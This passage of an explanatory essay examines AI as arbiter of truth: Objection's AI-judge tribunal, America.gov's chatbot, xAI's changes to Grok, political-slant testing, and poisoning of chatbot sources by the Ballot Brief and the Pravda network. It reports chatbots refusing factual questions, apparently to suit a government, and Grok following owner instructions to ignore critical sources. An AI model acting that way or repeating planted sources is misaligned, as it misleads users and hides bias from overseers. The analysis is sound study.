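Neither certifies that a claim is true. Stray argues that if people care about accuracy, the answer they approve will usually be rigorous, because a side will object if the answer leaves out its evidence. This is reasonable when each side has good evidence, but when one side has little, seeking equal approval pushes the AI to leave out the conclusion. People who believe that vaccines cause autism, for example, might well feel better represented by an answer that gave only their reasons than by one that added that large studies had found no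 link.

A fact-finder could avoid that pressure by seeking equal approval from both sides only for its summary of their arguments, much as a judge can state the losing side's case fairly and still reject it. Parents who distrust vaccines could confirm that an AI had described their reasons fairly, and the AI would then give its finding separately, without needing their approval.

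## Objection, a private tribunal with AI judges

The Australian businessman Aron D'Souza launched Objection, a private tribunal, in April 2026. Anyone could pay to challenge a published claim. Human investigators gathered evidence, and five AI models ruled on whether the claim was true. A Community Note appears only if people from both camps approve it, but Objection would rule at one side's request, even if the claim's author refused to take part. The company took the site down in late May, saying it was rebuilding it.

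D'Souza was already known for organising a lawsuit against the gossip site Gawker. After Gawker published a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, the investor Peter Thiel secretly paid for Hogan to sue for invasion of privacy. Hogan won $140 million in 2016, which led Gawker to file for bankruptcy three months later. Thiel had his own grievance, since Gawker had revealed in 2007 that he was gay. Thiel later invested in Objection.

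### From complaint to score

A case began with a specific statement that evidence could prove false, taken from an article, a broadcast, a social media post or a research report. The objector, the company's term for the person who filed the complaint, didn't have to be the subject of the statement. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* points out that a competitor, a political ally or a stranger could also file.

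According to Objection's *What Happens If The Author Doesn't Respond?*, the company then notified the author, who had 24 hours to respond before the investigation began. The author could end the case at this stage by offering a correction, retraction or apology that the objector accepted. Objection's *Author FAQ* explains that if the author disputed what the statement meant, an AI worked out what it alleged, and the objector chose between the AI's reading and the author's. This rule is sensible because it makes it harder to win by attacking something the author never meant.

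One of the tribunal's first verdicts depended on how the panel interpreted a phrase. Smith (2026), in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*, reports that the company brought two cases itself as demonstrations. The panel rejected a claim by the commentator Candace Owens that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is a man. It also rejected a 2021 CNN claim that the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted a "horse dewormer", ivermectin, as a treatment for COVID-19, because Rogan had been talking about the version that doctors prescribe to people. But vets give ivermectin to horses, so CNN could have defended its phrase as rude but accurate. More evidence about Rogan wouldn't have settled what the phrase implied.

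Objection ranked the evidence in the investigators' file by how close it was to the event. Court filings, emails and transaction records ranked highest, and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" ranked lowest, according to The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google then each voted "true", "false" or "insufficient evidence". They used the civil courts' standard of proof, which Objection put at 51%. The company promised to publish the verdict with the evidence and the reasoning.

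The verdict also affected the author's "Honor Index", a score from 0 to 1,000 that the company hoped would become a public ranking of journalists. The company had not yet published a score for any real journalist, according to Oligarch Watch's *An oligarch's dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI*.

A losing author could appeal by presenting new evidence, a specific error in the reasoning or a fault in the procedure, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest. Objection's *Judgments & Appeals* adds that the company would label the verdict "in course of appeal" during the appeal. On paper, this is better than the Rootclaim debate, which had no way to reopen a verdict. But the rules didn't name anyone outside the company who would hear the appeal.

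### What the fee paid for

News reports gave $2,000 as the starting price. The price list in Objection's *Understanding Pricing and How Costs Are Calculated* starts a little higher.

| Price | Investigators | Posts on the objector's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | Early in their careers | None |
| $5,000 | From journalism, law enforcement or intelligence | 50 a day, until 24 hours after the verdict |
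| $15,000 | Former FBI, CIA or NSA staff | 200 a day, until 30 days after the verdict |

The last column shows the most damaging thing about the service. The posts in the $5,000 package stopped a day after the verdict, so they presumably started before it. The company was therefore selling one party a publicity campaign about a case the company itself would judge. The price list didn't make the posts conditional on that party winning. Kantrowitz's plan for a science court barred anyone from acting as both advocate and judge.

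The investigators' pay is harder to assess. They received 70% of the fee when their evidence "materially supports the case determination", according to Objection's *Pricing & Fees*. Evidence that cleared the author could also count, so the rule didn't openly favour the objector. But an investigator who searched thoroughly and found too little evidence for any verdict might have earned less than one who found a reason to vote "true" or "false". All the money also came from objectors, so an investigator who kept disappointing them would have hurt Objection's business.

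Even a fair panel would have produced a skewed record, because it examined only the complaints someone had paid to file. Suppose newspapers make as many mistakes about nurses as about heirs, but heirs are ten times as likely to file. The public record would then show ten times as many mistakes about heirs, even if every verdict was correct. Readers who used the record to judge newspapers' reliability would mostly be measuring how often each one wrote about rich people.

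D'Souza promoted the service as a way for anyone to fight the press like a billionaire, but he seems to have expected rich customers. In *The website putting journalists on trial*, Roush (2026) quotes him telling The Hollywood Reporter that the ideal customer had "low distribution but high wealth". His example was Michael Sackler, an heir to the family behind Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin.

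### Authors who never agreed

Sackler was also the first outside customer. He challenged a five-year-old Hollywood Reporter article by Gary Baum, which quoted an inequality researcher as saying that Sackler was "seeking an identity makeover" through his ethical investment firm. This is an opinion about Sackler's motives. The rules required a falsifiable statement and supposedly excluded vague opinions, so it's hard to see why the company took the case.

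Baum learned of the case on 21 April from an email linking to a page headed "Sackler v Baum (2026)", where a clock was counting down to the verdict. In the opening of his article, which appears in beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*, he says he replied that his magazine stood by the story and that he would like to write about the company instead.

Under the rules in Objection's *Declining & Default Judgment*, the company could enter a judgment against an author who did not take part if the objector's case passed a minimum threshold. The author's score would fall, and the permanent record would show that the author had been "notified but chose not to participate". Courts also enter default judgments, but their authority comes from laws that apply to everyone and that voters can change, while Objection's came from rules on its own website.

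Both sides could consent to Objection's tribunal by signing an arbitration agreement beforehand, which could make the verdict binding. According to Salon, people connected with the company could ask a reporter to sign one before they gave an interview. A reporter who signs to get an important interview has agreed to the tribunal but had no say in choosing the judges. Wilf and Miller, by contrast, chose their judges together before the COVID-19 debate.

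The rules also disadvantage the author on evidence. Objection's *Glossary* puts the burden of proof on the author, although the *Author FAQ* suggests that a published claim stands until the evidence shows otherwise. The difference would matter most for stories that rely on anonymous sources. In April 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, sued The Atlantic over an article about his conduct that cited more than two dozen anonymous sources. Patel strongly denied the claims. D'Souza considered this exactly the kind of dispute his tribunal was meant for, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. But if The Atlantic had to prove its story with anonymous sources, which the tribunal ranked as the weakest evidence, it could lose even if the story was entirely true.

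D'Souza answered that journalists could upload their sources' identities to the AI, which would take them into account. Franz Wild, who edits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, told Smith that sharing confidential material could endanger sources, and that even courts generally don't require it. D'Souza replied that anonymous sources are unverifiable and let journalists make unsupported allegations. He is right that readers can't check anonymous sources. A fact-finder could reasonably answer "insufficient evidence" for that reason, as long as it didn't count that answer against the journalist.

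### Whether the press needs a judge

D'Souza's best argument is that suing takes too much time and money. The Gawker case took ten years and about $10 million, he told Smith, and few people wronged by a newspaper can afford anything like that. He also said that most wealthy people he knew wanted an independent report clearing their name more than damages. When Objection launched, he said that "only journalists can publish verdicts without due process" and promised to do in 72 hours what takes a court five to ten years.

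The last claim is overstated, since newspapers can be sued and a lawsuit put Gawker out of business. Gawker is also a strange example for a tribunal that rules on truth. As The Intercept notes, Gawker's story about Hogan was accurate and it had the video. Hogan won because Gawker had invaded his privacy, which Objection's panel had no power to consider. But the gap D'Souza describes is real, and a cheap, fast way to correct a false story would be valuable to people who can't afford a libel lawyer. A fund that paid for cases regardless of the complainant's wealth would serve them better than charging them fees.

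Many critics thought the service existed to intimidate reporters. Chris Mattei, a civil rights and defamation lawyer, called it "a high-tech protection racket for the rich and powerful" (Williamson, 2026, *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists*). Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told SAN that it was a recipe for sending mobs to harass journalists, but she also doubted that people would take its verdicts seriously. Salon similarly argued that the tribunal could do nothing if journalists refused to cooperate. Both criticisms can be true, because a verdict that persuades nobody could still take up several days of a freelance reporter's working time and give hostile readers something to quote.

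The backers' history, though it doesn't show that any verdict was wrong, gives journalists good reason to worry about capture, because the company chose the models, wrote their instructions and hired the investigators. D'Souza told Smith that nobody could trust Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk or Rupert Murdoch to be the arbiter of truth. He would need to explain why a company funded by Thiel is different. Saying that the AI decides isn't enough, because the company controls what the AI reads.

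After the site went down, a notice on it cited "feedback" as the reason and promised "an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. That is the company's own account, and a company with too few customers could give the same one. In June he confirmed to Williamson that he was planning a relaunch after "significant retooling", but didn't explain what would change. The company told Baum that it had dozens of cases waiting.

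### Five votes and one file

Using models from five companies is the best part of the design, because no single developer can decide a verdict. It could also make the verdicts more accurate. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time, every verdict is either true or false, and the models make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of the five are:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

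So the panel would be right 94% of the time. But if all five models always made the same mistakes, the panel would be right only 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

Voting can also make verdicts less accurate. If each of five independent models were right only 40% of the time on some subject, perhaps because the text they learned from was slanted, their majority vote would be right 32% of the time.

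Real models fall between full independence and complete overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. Those models are now old, and test questions aren't much like disputes over news stories, so we can't infer the accuracy of Objection's panel from either result, but both are a good reason not to count its five votes as five separate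 opinions.

Shared errors matter most when the panel is unanimous. Suppose one case in ten contains a trap that fools all five models, such as a forged email that none of them can detect. On the other cases they err independently, and each model is right 80% of the time overall. The majority would then be right about 89% of the time, not much worse than the 94% expected if all errors were independent. But about one in six unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with about one in a thousand with independent errors. A reader couldn't tell from a 5–0 vote whether the models' errors were shared or independent.

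All five models on Objection's panel read the same file, which was an obvious source of shared errors. One case concerned Hannah Broughton, a journalist at the British newspaper The Mirror, who had reported that Amazon workers had to keep working around a dead colleague. Her article repeated reporting by another outlet, The Western Edge. The Intercept found that the file included other articles that repeated The Western Edge's story, but not the story itself. Adding more models would not make up for the missing document. The models could also mistake several copies of one report for independent confirmation, the same error as treating overlapping clues about COVID-19 as separate.

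The Broughton file also listed its investigator as anonymous, although Objection told users that it didn't allow anonymous participation. D'Souza said that keeping the investigator anonymous prevented bribery and that the company would publish the name when the case ended. The precaution is reasonable, and journalists give much the same reason for protecting their sources.

All five models also took instructions from another AI, which the company called Judicial-Purpose Transformer. Objection's *How AI-Powered Judgments Work* claims that these instructions "eliminate biases and hallucinations", but no known method does this. A mistake in the instructions would reach all five models. The company could have tested for this by rerunning old cases with different instructions, or with two investigators who prepared separate files, and publishing how often the verdict changed.

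### The AI jury in North Carolina

A mock trial at the University of North Carolina shows another way a panel can lose its independence. *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, by Cade, describes the trial, held on 24 October 2025, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a case adapted from a real one. Prosecutors accused Henry Justus, a black 17-year-old, of helping to rob a white 15-year-old at their school. The victim said Justus stood behind him "menacingly" while another student took his money. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses, and a librarian fed the models a live transcript.

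The three models discussed the case for nearly 13 minutes and acquitted Justus unanimously. UNC-Chapel Hill's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) reports that ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude argued that standing nearby and reacting ambiguously did not prove a shared intent to rob, and Grok was "torn". ChatGPT switched to acquittal after reading the others' responses.

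ChatGPT may have switched because Claude had the better argument, which is what a jury's discussion is for, or it may have gone along with the others. The final 3–0 vote doesn't show which. Objection avoided this problem by counting its models' votes separately. A panel could get the benefits of both discussion and separate votes by recording each model's verdict before and after the discussion and publishing both.

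In the real case, the court convicted the defendant, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. The outcome doesn't show whether the humans or the models were right, because nobody has an independent record of what Justus intended. Jon Guze, a lawyer at the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the models read a transcript and couldn't watch the witnesses. The standard of proof may have mattered more. All three models acquitted because the evidence left room for doubt, but the same evidence might have been enough to find that Justus had helped under Objection's 51% standard.

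## The America.gov chatbot and control by governments and owners

Objection's critics worried that the company controlled what its AI judges read. On America.gov, the US government's chatbot, the administration has that control, and people ask the chatbot about the administration's claims. President Trump launched the site on 29 September 2026. The chatbot first said that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, which Trump denies, but within hours it refused to answer the question. The next day it answered some users but not others. Reports from those two days don't show whether an official ordered the change, and outsiders can't check, because the government keeps the chatbot's instructions private.

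Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the White House's National Design Studio built America.gov and that the General Services Administration, which handles shared services for federal agencies, runs it. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok generate the answers from about 29,000 government websites and link to the pages they used. So far the site only answers questions, but in 2027 people should be able to use it to apply for services such as passports and Medicare.

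### Two days of answers and refusals

The chatbot's first answers contradicted Trump on several subjects besides the election. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (ABC News, 2026) reports that when Associated Press reporters asked about a possible third term, the chatbot answered that nobody may be elected president more than twice and that Trump already had been. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. Trump said at the launch that he was the first president to forgo a salary, but the chatbot listed three earlier presidents who had done so. It cited the National Archives' 2020 count of 306 electoral votes for Biden and 232 for Trump, according to Katz's *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (2026).

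The chatbot began refusing questions while Trump was still speaking. When the reporters asked about the election again, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when they asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a court had convicted him of felonies, which are both matters of public record.

On the morning of 30 September, a journalist at Axios asked the America.gov chatbot about the 2020 election, the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace, and it refused to answer any of the three questions. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Rewording a question sometimes changed the result. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering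 all three questions for Lotz again.

Reports about inflation are harder to reconcile. When CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale asked on the first day whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history, the chatbot said no, since the rate was 3% when he took office. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relays Dale's report that it refused the question a day later. But AFP got a plain "No" that same day when it asked whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to the news agency's report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The questions were worded differently, so both reports may be right.

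The White House told reporters that the site would "continue to be updated" with the most accurate and reliable federal information. This statement neither confirms nor denies that anyone changed the answers. The GSA did not immediately reply when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails.

### Whether someone changed it on purpose

Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) ran in Fortune under a headline stating that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the article reports only that the answers changed. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, called the change censorship. Dale wrote more carefully that the administration "appears" to have changed the chatbot, and AFP said it was unclear whether it had.

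There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, told Axios that a question about an election may be so close to what a model treats as too political that the model answers or refuses by chance. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so a refusal given to one user could be shown to others.

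Storage can't explain much of this. It could make one accidental refusal look like a policy for a couple of hours, but it couldn't produce refusals to several different questions or keep them going overnight. Chance and the two models explain the second day fairly well. They are less convincing for the first, when refusals on at least three subjects appeared soon after the launch. The most likely explanation is probably that somebody tightened an instruction about political topics that day and the models applied it unevenly. This is only a guess from the pattern, and the same vague instruction may have been there from the start.

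Even if someone did tighten the chatbot's guardrails, they might have done so only to end the publicity. A website for passports had become a national news story about a disputed election, and many officials of either party would want that to stop. If the aim was to hide the 2020 result, it didn't work for long. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a foundation that evaluates AI, raised a more troubling possibility with Axios, that the guardrails were shaping answers to suit the president or his party. A dated history of the chatbot's instructions would do much to settle the matter.

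The site's reach is likely to grow in the meantime. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management launched the chatbot in October and planned to integrate it with America.gov. The integration will bring in more politically awkward questions, such as how many federal employees have left under Trump. His executive order also gives the White House budget office until 28 December 2026 to tell agencies how to connect their larger online services. People who renew a passport on the site may well get used to asking it about other things.

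### Why a refusal is harder to catch than a lie

If the chatbot had answered that Trump won in 2020, anyone could have used the National Archives to show that the answer was false. A refusal doesn't contradict any record, and it has a respectable justification, since most people would agree that a government website shouldn't offer political commentary. To show that a refusal is biased, a critic has to show that the chatbot would have answered a similar question whose answer suited the government better.

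Ordinary accuracy tests can reward biased refusals. Suppose a tester asks two chatbots the same 100 factual questions. The true answers to 50 of them embarrass the government, and the true answers to the other 50 embarrass the opposition. The first chatbot answers everything and makes five random mistakes, so it scores 95%. The second refuses 40 of the questions that embarrass the government and answers the remaining 60 correctly. If the tester counts only the answers given, the second chatbot scores 100%, although it has given users ten facts that embarrass the government and 50 that embarrass the opposition.

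Paired questions can reveal this. A tester could ask America.gov who won in 2020 and who won in 2024, or whether Congress impeached Trump and whether it impeached Bill Clinton. The test can be small because, if a chatbot refuses five of ten questions at random and five of the ten are awkward for the government, the chance that it refuses exactly those five is 1 in 252. The tester would have to space the questions out or vary their wording to avoid counting stored answers as fresh ones.

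Paired tests can miss bias. A chatbot that refused every question about past elections would pass, but its refusals would help Trump more than Biden, because only Trump disputes the official result. More generally, refusing to answer either side's questions favours whoever contradicts the record. Some false claims also have no counterpart on the other side to test.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They counted refusals separately from answers that omitted or played down important facts. Both occurred in models from across these regions, but mostly on subjects sensitive to the audience in the developer's own country. Readers have even less reason to be suspicious of a fluent answer with one fact missing than of a refusal.

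Declining to answer can still be the right choice. In August 2024, election officials from five US states complained that Grok was giving out false ballot deadlines. In response, X had Grok direct users to Vote.gov before answering questions about the election (Fortune, 2024). The officials' request and their reasons were public, and users got a better source than the chatbot. America.gov could do something similar by declining to comment on the 2020 election and linking to the National Archives' count.

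### What xAI changed in Grok

Much more is known about the changes xAI made to Grok in 2025, partly because the company and Musk talked about them.

| Month in 2025 | What changed | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| February | Instructions told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Users got Grok to reveal the instructions, and xAI blamed an employee |
| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects | The replies were public, and xAI admitted an "unauthorized modification" |
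| July | Instructions encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if well substantiated | xAI had been publishing Grok's instructions since May |

Days after the July change, Grok praised Hitler. The company apologised and blamed a separate update, which had left old instructions active for 16 hours. One of those instructions was not to worry about offending people.

Musk also announced changes to Grok after it gave answers he disliked. The Daily Beast reports that he promised a change after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. When Grok said that right-wing political violence had become more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, he called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". However, most published counts of deaths in the United States at the time supported Grok's answer.

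Publishing the instructions let outsiders test their effects. The New York Times put the same set of political questions to Grok under successive versions and found that, by 11 July, the changes had moved its answers right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mainly on social issues. An owner can therefore change a chatbot's politics with a few sentences, but not very precisely.

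An owner's views can also influence a chatbot's answers without an instruction. When Grok 4 came out that July, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on topics such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. The published instructions contained nothing about this. A log of instructions is useful but incomplete, so critics also need to be able to test the chatbot itself.

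America.gov compares badly with xAI on outside access to its instructions. xAI's record in 2025 was poor, but in at least two of the three cases outsiders could read the offending instruction. When Axios asked America.gov for its instructions, the chatbot refused to share or reconstruct them.

The government also writes the sources that America.gov uses, a power xAI lacks over Grok. In late 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency removed fossil fuels from its web page on the causes of climate change. The following September, the chatbot still attributed climate change to fossil fuels, citing federal climate-science pages. Because it draws on 29,000 websites, an edit to one may not matter much, but it might on a subject that a single agency dominates. The CDC, for example, has already rewritten its page on vaccines and autism.

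### The rules on truthful and neutral AI

A Trump administration executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles meant to keep bias out of the language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

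The budget office turned this into purchasing guidance in December 2025. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and suppliers must provide documents about how the model works and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. A supplier that doesn't comply can lose the contract and may have to pay for shutting its system down.

A second executive order that month mainly attacked state AI laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain how the law on deception applies to AI and when that law overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026. Such a statement explains how an agency interprets existing law, so even a final version would not bind companies or courts as a regulation does.

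The New Republic, in a hostile opinion piece, describes the statement as nine pages of reasonable-sounding consumer protection with weak sources. The statement's central statistic is that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them, and its footnote cites a Forbes article about research by Anthropic. An agency that polices unsupported claims should have cited the research itself. The underlying worry is still valid, as the experiments by He and colleagues showed.

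Much of the July 2025 order, as written, describes what people would want from a fact-finder. Models had made embarrassing political mistakes, such as in 2024, when Google's image generator drew black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War and Google apologised. A government that buys a model for millions of citizens may reasonably insist that it get history right. The order also lets companies comply by disclosing their system prompts and test results, which would help critics of any party if they were also made public.

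Someone has to decide what counts as true and neutral, and under these rules the agency paying for the model does. The only ideology the order names is one its drafters oppose, and the president who signed it still claims to have won the 2020 election. According to The New Republic, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned soon after the order that such a vague standard would act as a constant threat, and that companies would do more than the law required rather than find out what it meant. The New Republic argues that this is already happening.

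If so, the companies had not gone very far by September 2026. More than a year after the order, models from two suppliers contradicted the president at his own launch event. The AI search tool on Trump's social network had also contradicted him weeks after he signed the order. Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, found that it answered that the 2020 election wasn't stolen and that tariffs are a tax on Americans. It is evidently hard to get a model to repeat a false claim that contradicts most of its training data. It is much easier to get a model to refuse, and the Brennan Center's argument would predict that kind of over-compliance.

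The rules also do little about refusals. A model that declines to say who won the 2020 presidential election hasn't given an untruthful answer, and its refusal can pass as neutral. Most of the duties also fall on the companies that supply the models, but the government operates the America.gov chatbot. A better rule would require the government to publish the instructions for any chatbot it offers to the public, with the date of each change.

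### How testers measure political slant

Testers can ask people whether an answer looks slanted. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford showed more than 10,000 Americans answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. Most models seemed to these readers to lean left, and on 18 of the questions both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models that way. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people judged the answers less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

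The agreement between parties is the strongest part of this result, since Democrats had little reason to complain about a left-wing answer. An average alone would not show whether the parties agreed. If each person scores an answer −1 for leaning left, +1 for leaning right and 0 for neutral, an answer that everybody considers neutral averages 0, but so does one that half the public thinks is left-wing propaganda and the other half thinks is right-wing propaganda. A test for use in political disputes should therefore report each party's ratings separately.

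Another method compares how a model responds to opposite requests. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for and against a policy. Anthropic scored whether the model helped equally with both, acknowledged opposing views and refused either request. It tested its own models along with competitors', and all of those models are now old. But the design would work on America.gov, and it shows when a chatbot refuses one side more often than the other, which ratings of single answers would miss.

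According to FedScoop, David Shive, the GSA's chief information officer, said in 2025 that USAi, the government's platform for federal agencies, compares AI models directly and measures their biases. He described the scores as information for agencies. If the government also published the scores and the questions, people outside it could judge whether its definition of bias was fair.

These tests mostly concern opinions, such as whether the government should ban a type of gun. Such questions have no correct answer, so a chatbot that always takes one side is slanted. But a chatbot that says Biden won in 2020 is accurate, even if many Republicans rate the answer as left-leaning. A developer that trained its model until both parties saw no slant in any answer could end up with a model that was vague about the election. Slant on factual questions has to be measured against the evidence, by checking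 whether the model makes more mistakes, requires more proof or refuses more often when the facts are unfavorable to one side.

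## How outsiders shape chatbot answers through the sources they read

Owners and governments can change a chatbot's answers by rewriting its instructions. People without that access can change its answers by publishing pages that it reads. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a one-person website called the Ballot Brief became a frequent source for chatbots' answers about the candidates. Nobody has found bad intent behind the site. Russian propagandists have tried to get chatbots to read their pages, and researchers disagree about how well this has worked.

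### The Ballot Brief

Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, used teams of AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates from across the web for his website, the Ballot Brief. He wanted both people and chatbots to read it. To test whether he had succeeded, Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* for The Washington Post, asked chatbots from six companies for a guide to every race at an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

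The site contained many mistakes. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this to the reporters. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one person. Other small sites caused similar errors. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that ChatGPT had put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district because a site called myvotega.com had done so. The site's owner was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he said. He fixed the error. These were easy questions for political ones, since states publish who is on the ballot.

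The chatbots then changed in different directions. OpenAI corrected its source quickly, but only after the Post had run thousands of tests and shared the results. In a second round of tests, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell to 4%. Claude had at first relied on established guides run by non-profits, but in the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief, and Anthropic did not explain why. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) adds that Copilot's citations fell after the story ran, while Claude's rose.

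The Ballot Brief also had less competition because Ballotpedia, a long-established guide with about 90 staff, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT through faulty security settings. The founder of another AI-made election site, Smarter.Vote, thinks chatbots use his site because it cites its sources. Chua similarly concludes that the chatbots selected sources for structure rather than reliability. That structure is easy to produce, because an AI can format a thousand profiles with footnotes in less time than a person needs to check one.

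### Retrieval, training and questions with few good sources

The Ballot Brief reached users through retrieval. A new page can affect answers as soon as a chatbot's search finds it, and the user may see a link to it. The company can drop the page just as quickly. Text can also reach a model through training, before anyone asks a question. That text has no link attached, and the company can't simply delete it from the finished model.

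Chatbots that look up sources are easiest to mislead on topics that few good sources cover, which researchers call data voids. One bad page may be the only match for a question on such a topic, whereas a search on a well-covered topic would also find dozens of better pages. Invented events, such as the capture of a village, are especially hard to handle because newspapers don't usually report that something didn't happen.

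Russian state media reported in July 2026 that Russian forces had taken a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. According to *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, the capture had not happened, and no mainstream outlet covered it. Mistral Large, a French model, was asked about the capture eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for it to stating it as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

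GDI asked both models many questions of this kind and reported that they repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. That figure counts even Claude's careful answer about Volnoye as a repetition. Mistral presented the claim as true in only about a third of its answers, and Claude in about a fifth. GDI also chose topics on which it already knew Kremlin-aligned sites had little competition, so the rates for ordinary questions should be much lower.

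Chatbots have few reliable sources to draw on when news first breaks. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. A correction a week later may be too late for people who have already voted.

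### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. It mostly copies Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

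*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The report also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

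*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reported a much smaller problem. On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, usually without endorsing its claims. All 34 links appeared in answers to the ten narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims.

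The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, keeping some of them secret, and not separating chatbots that repeated a claim from those that flagged it. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, which lists the 48.2% of answers that debunked the claims separately from the 33.5% that repeated them. The secrecy is a better reason for doubt, because outsiders can't repeat a test without the questions.

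Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, argues that the two results are compatible because both point to obscure topics, but that can't fully explain the difference. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's own audit and produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had been among those 160, the rate would have been only 13%. The second team tested fewer chatbots, and the companies had almost seven weeks to react to bad publicity, longer than OpenAI needed with the Ballot Brief.

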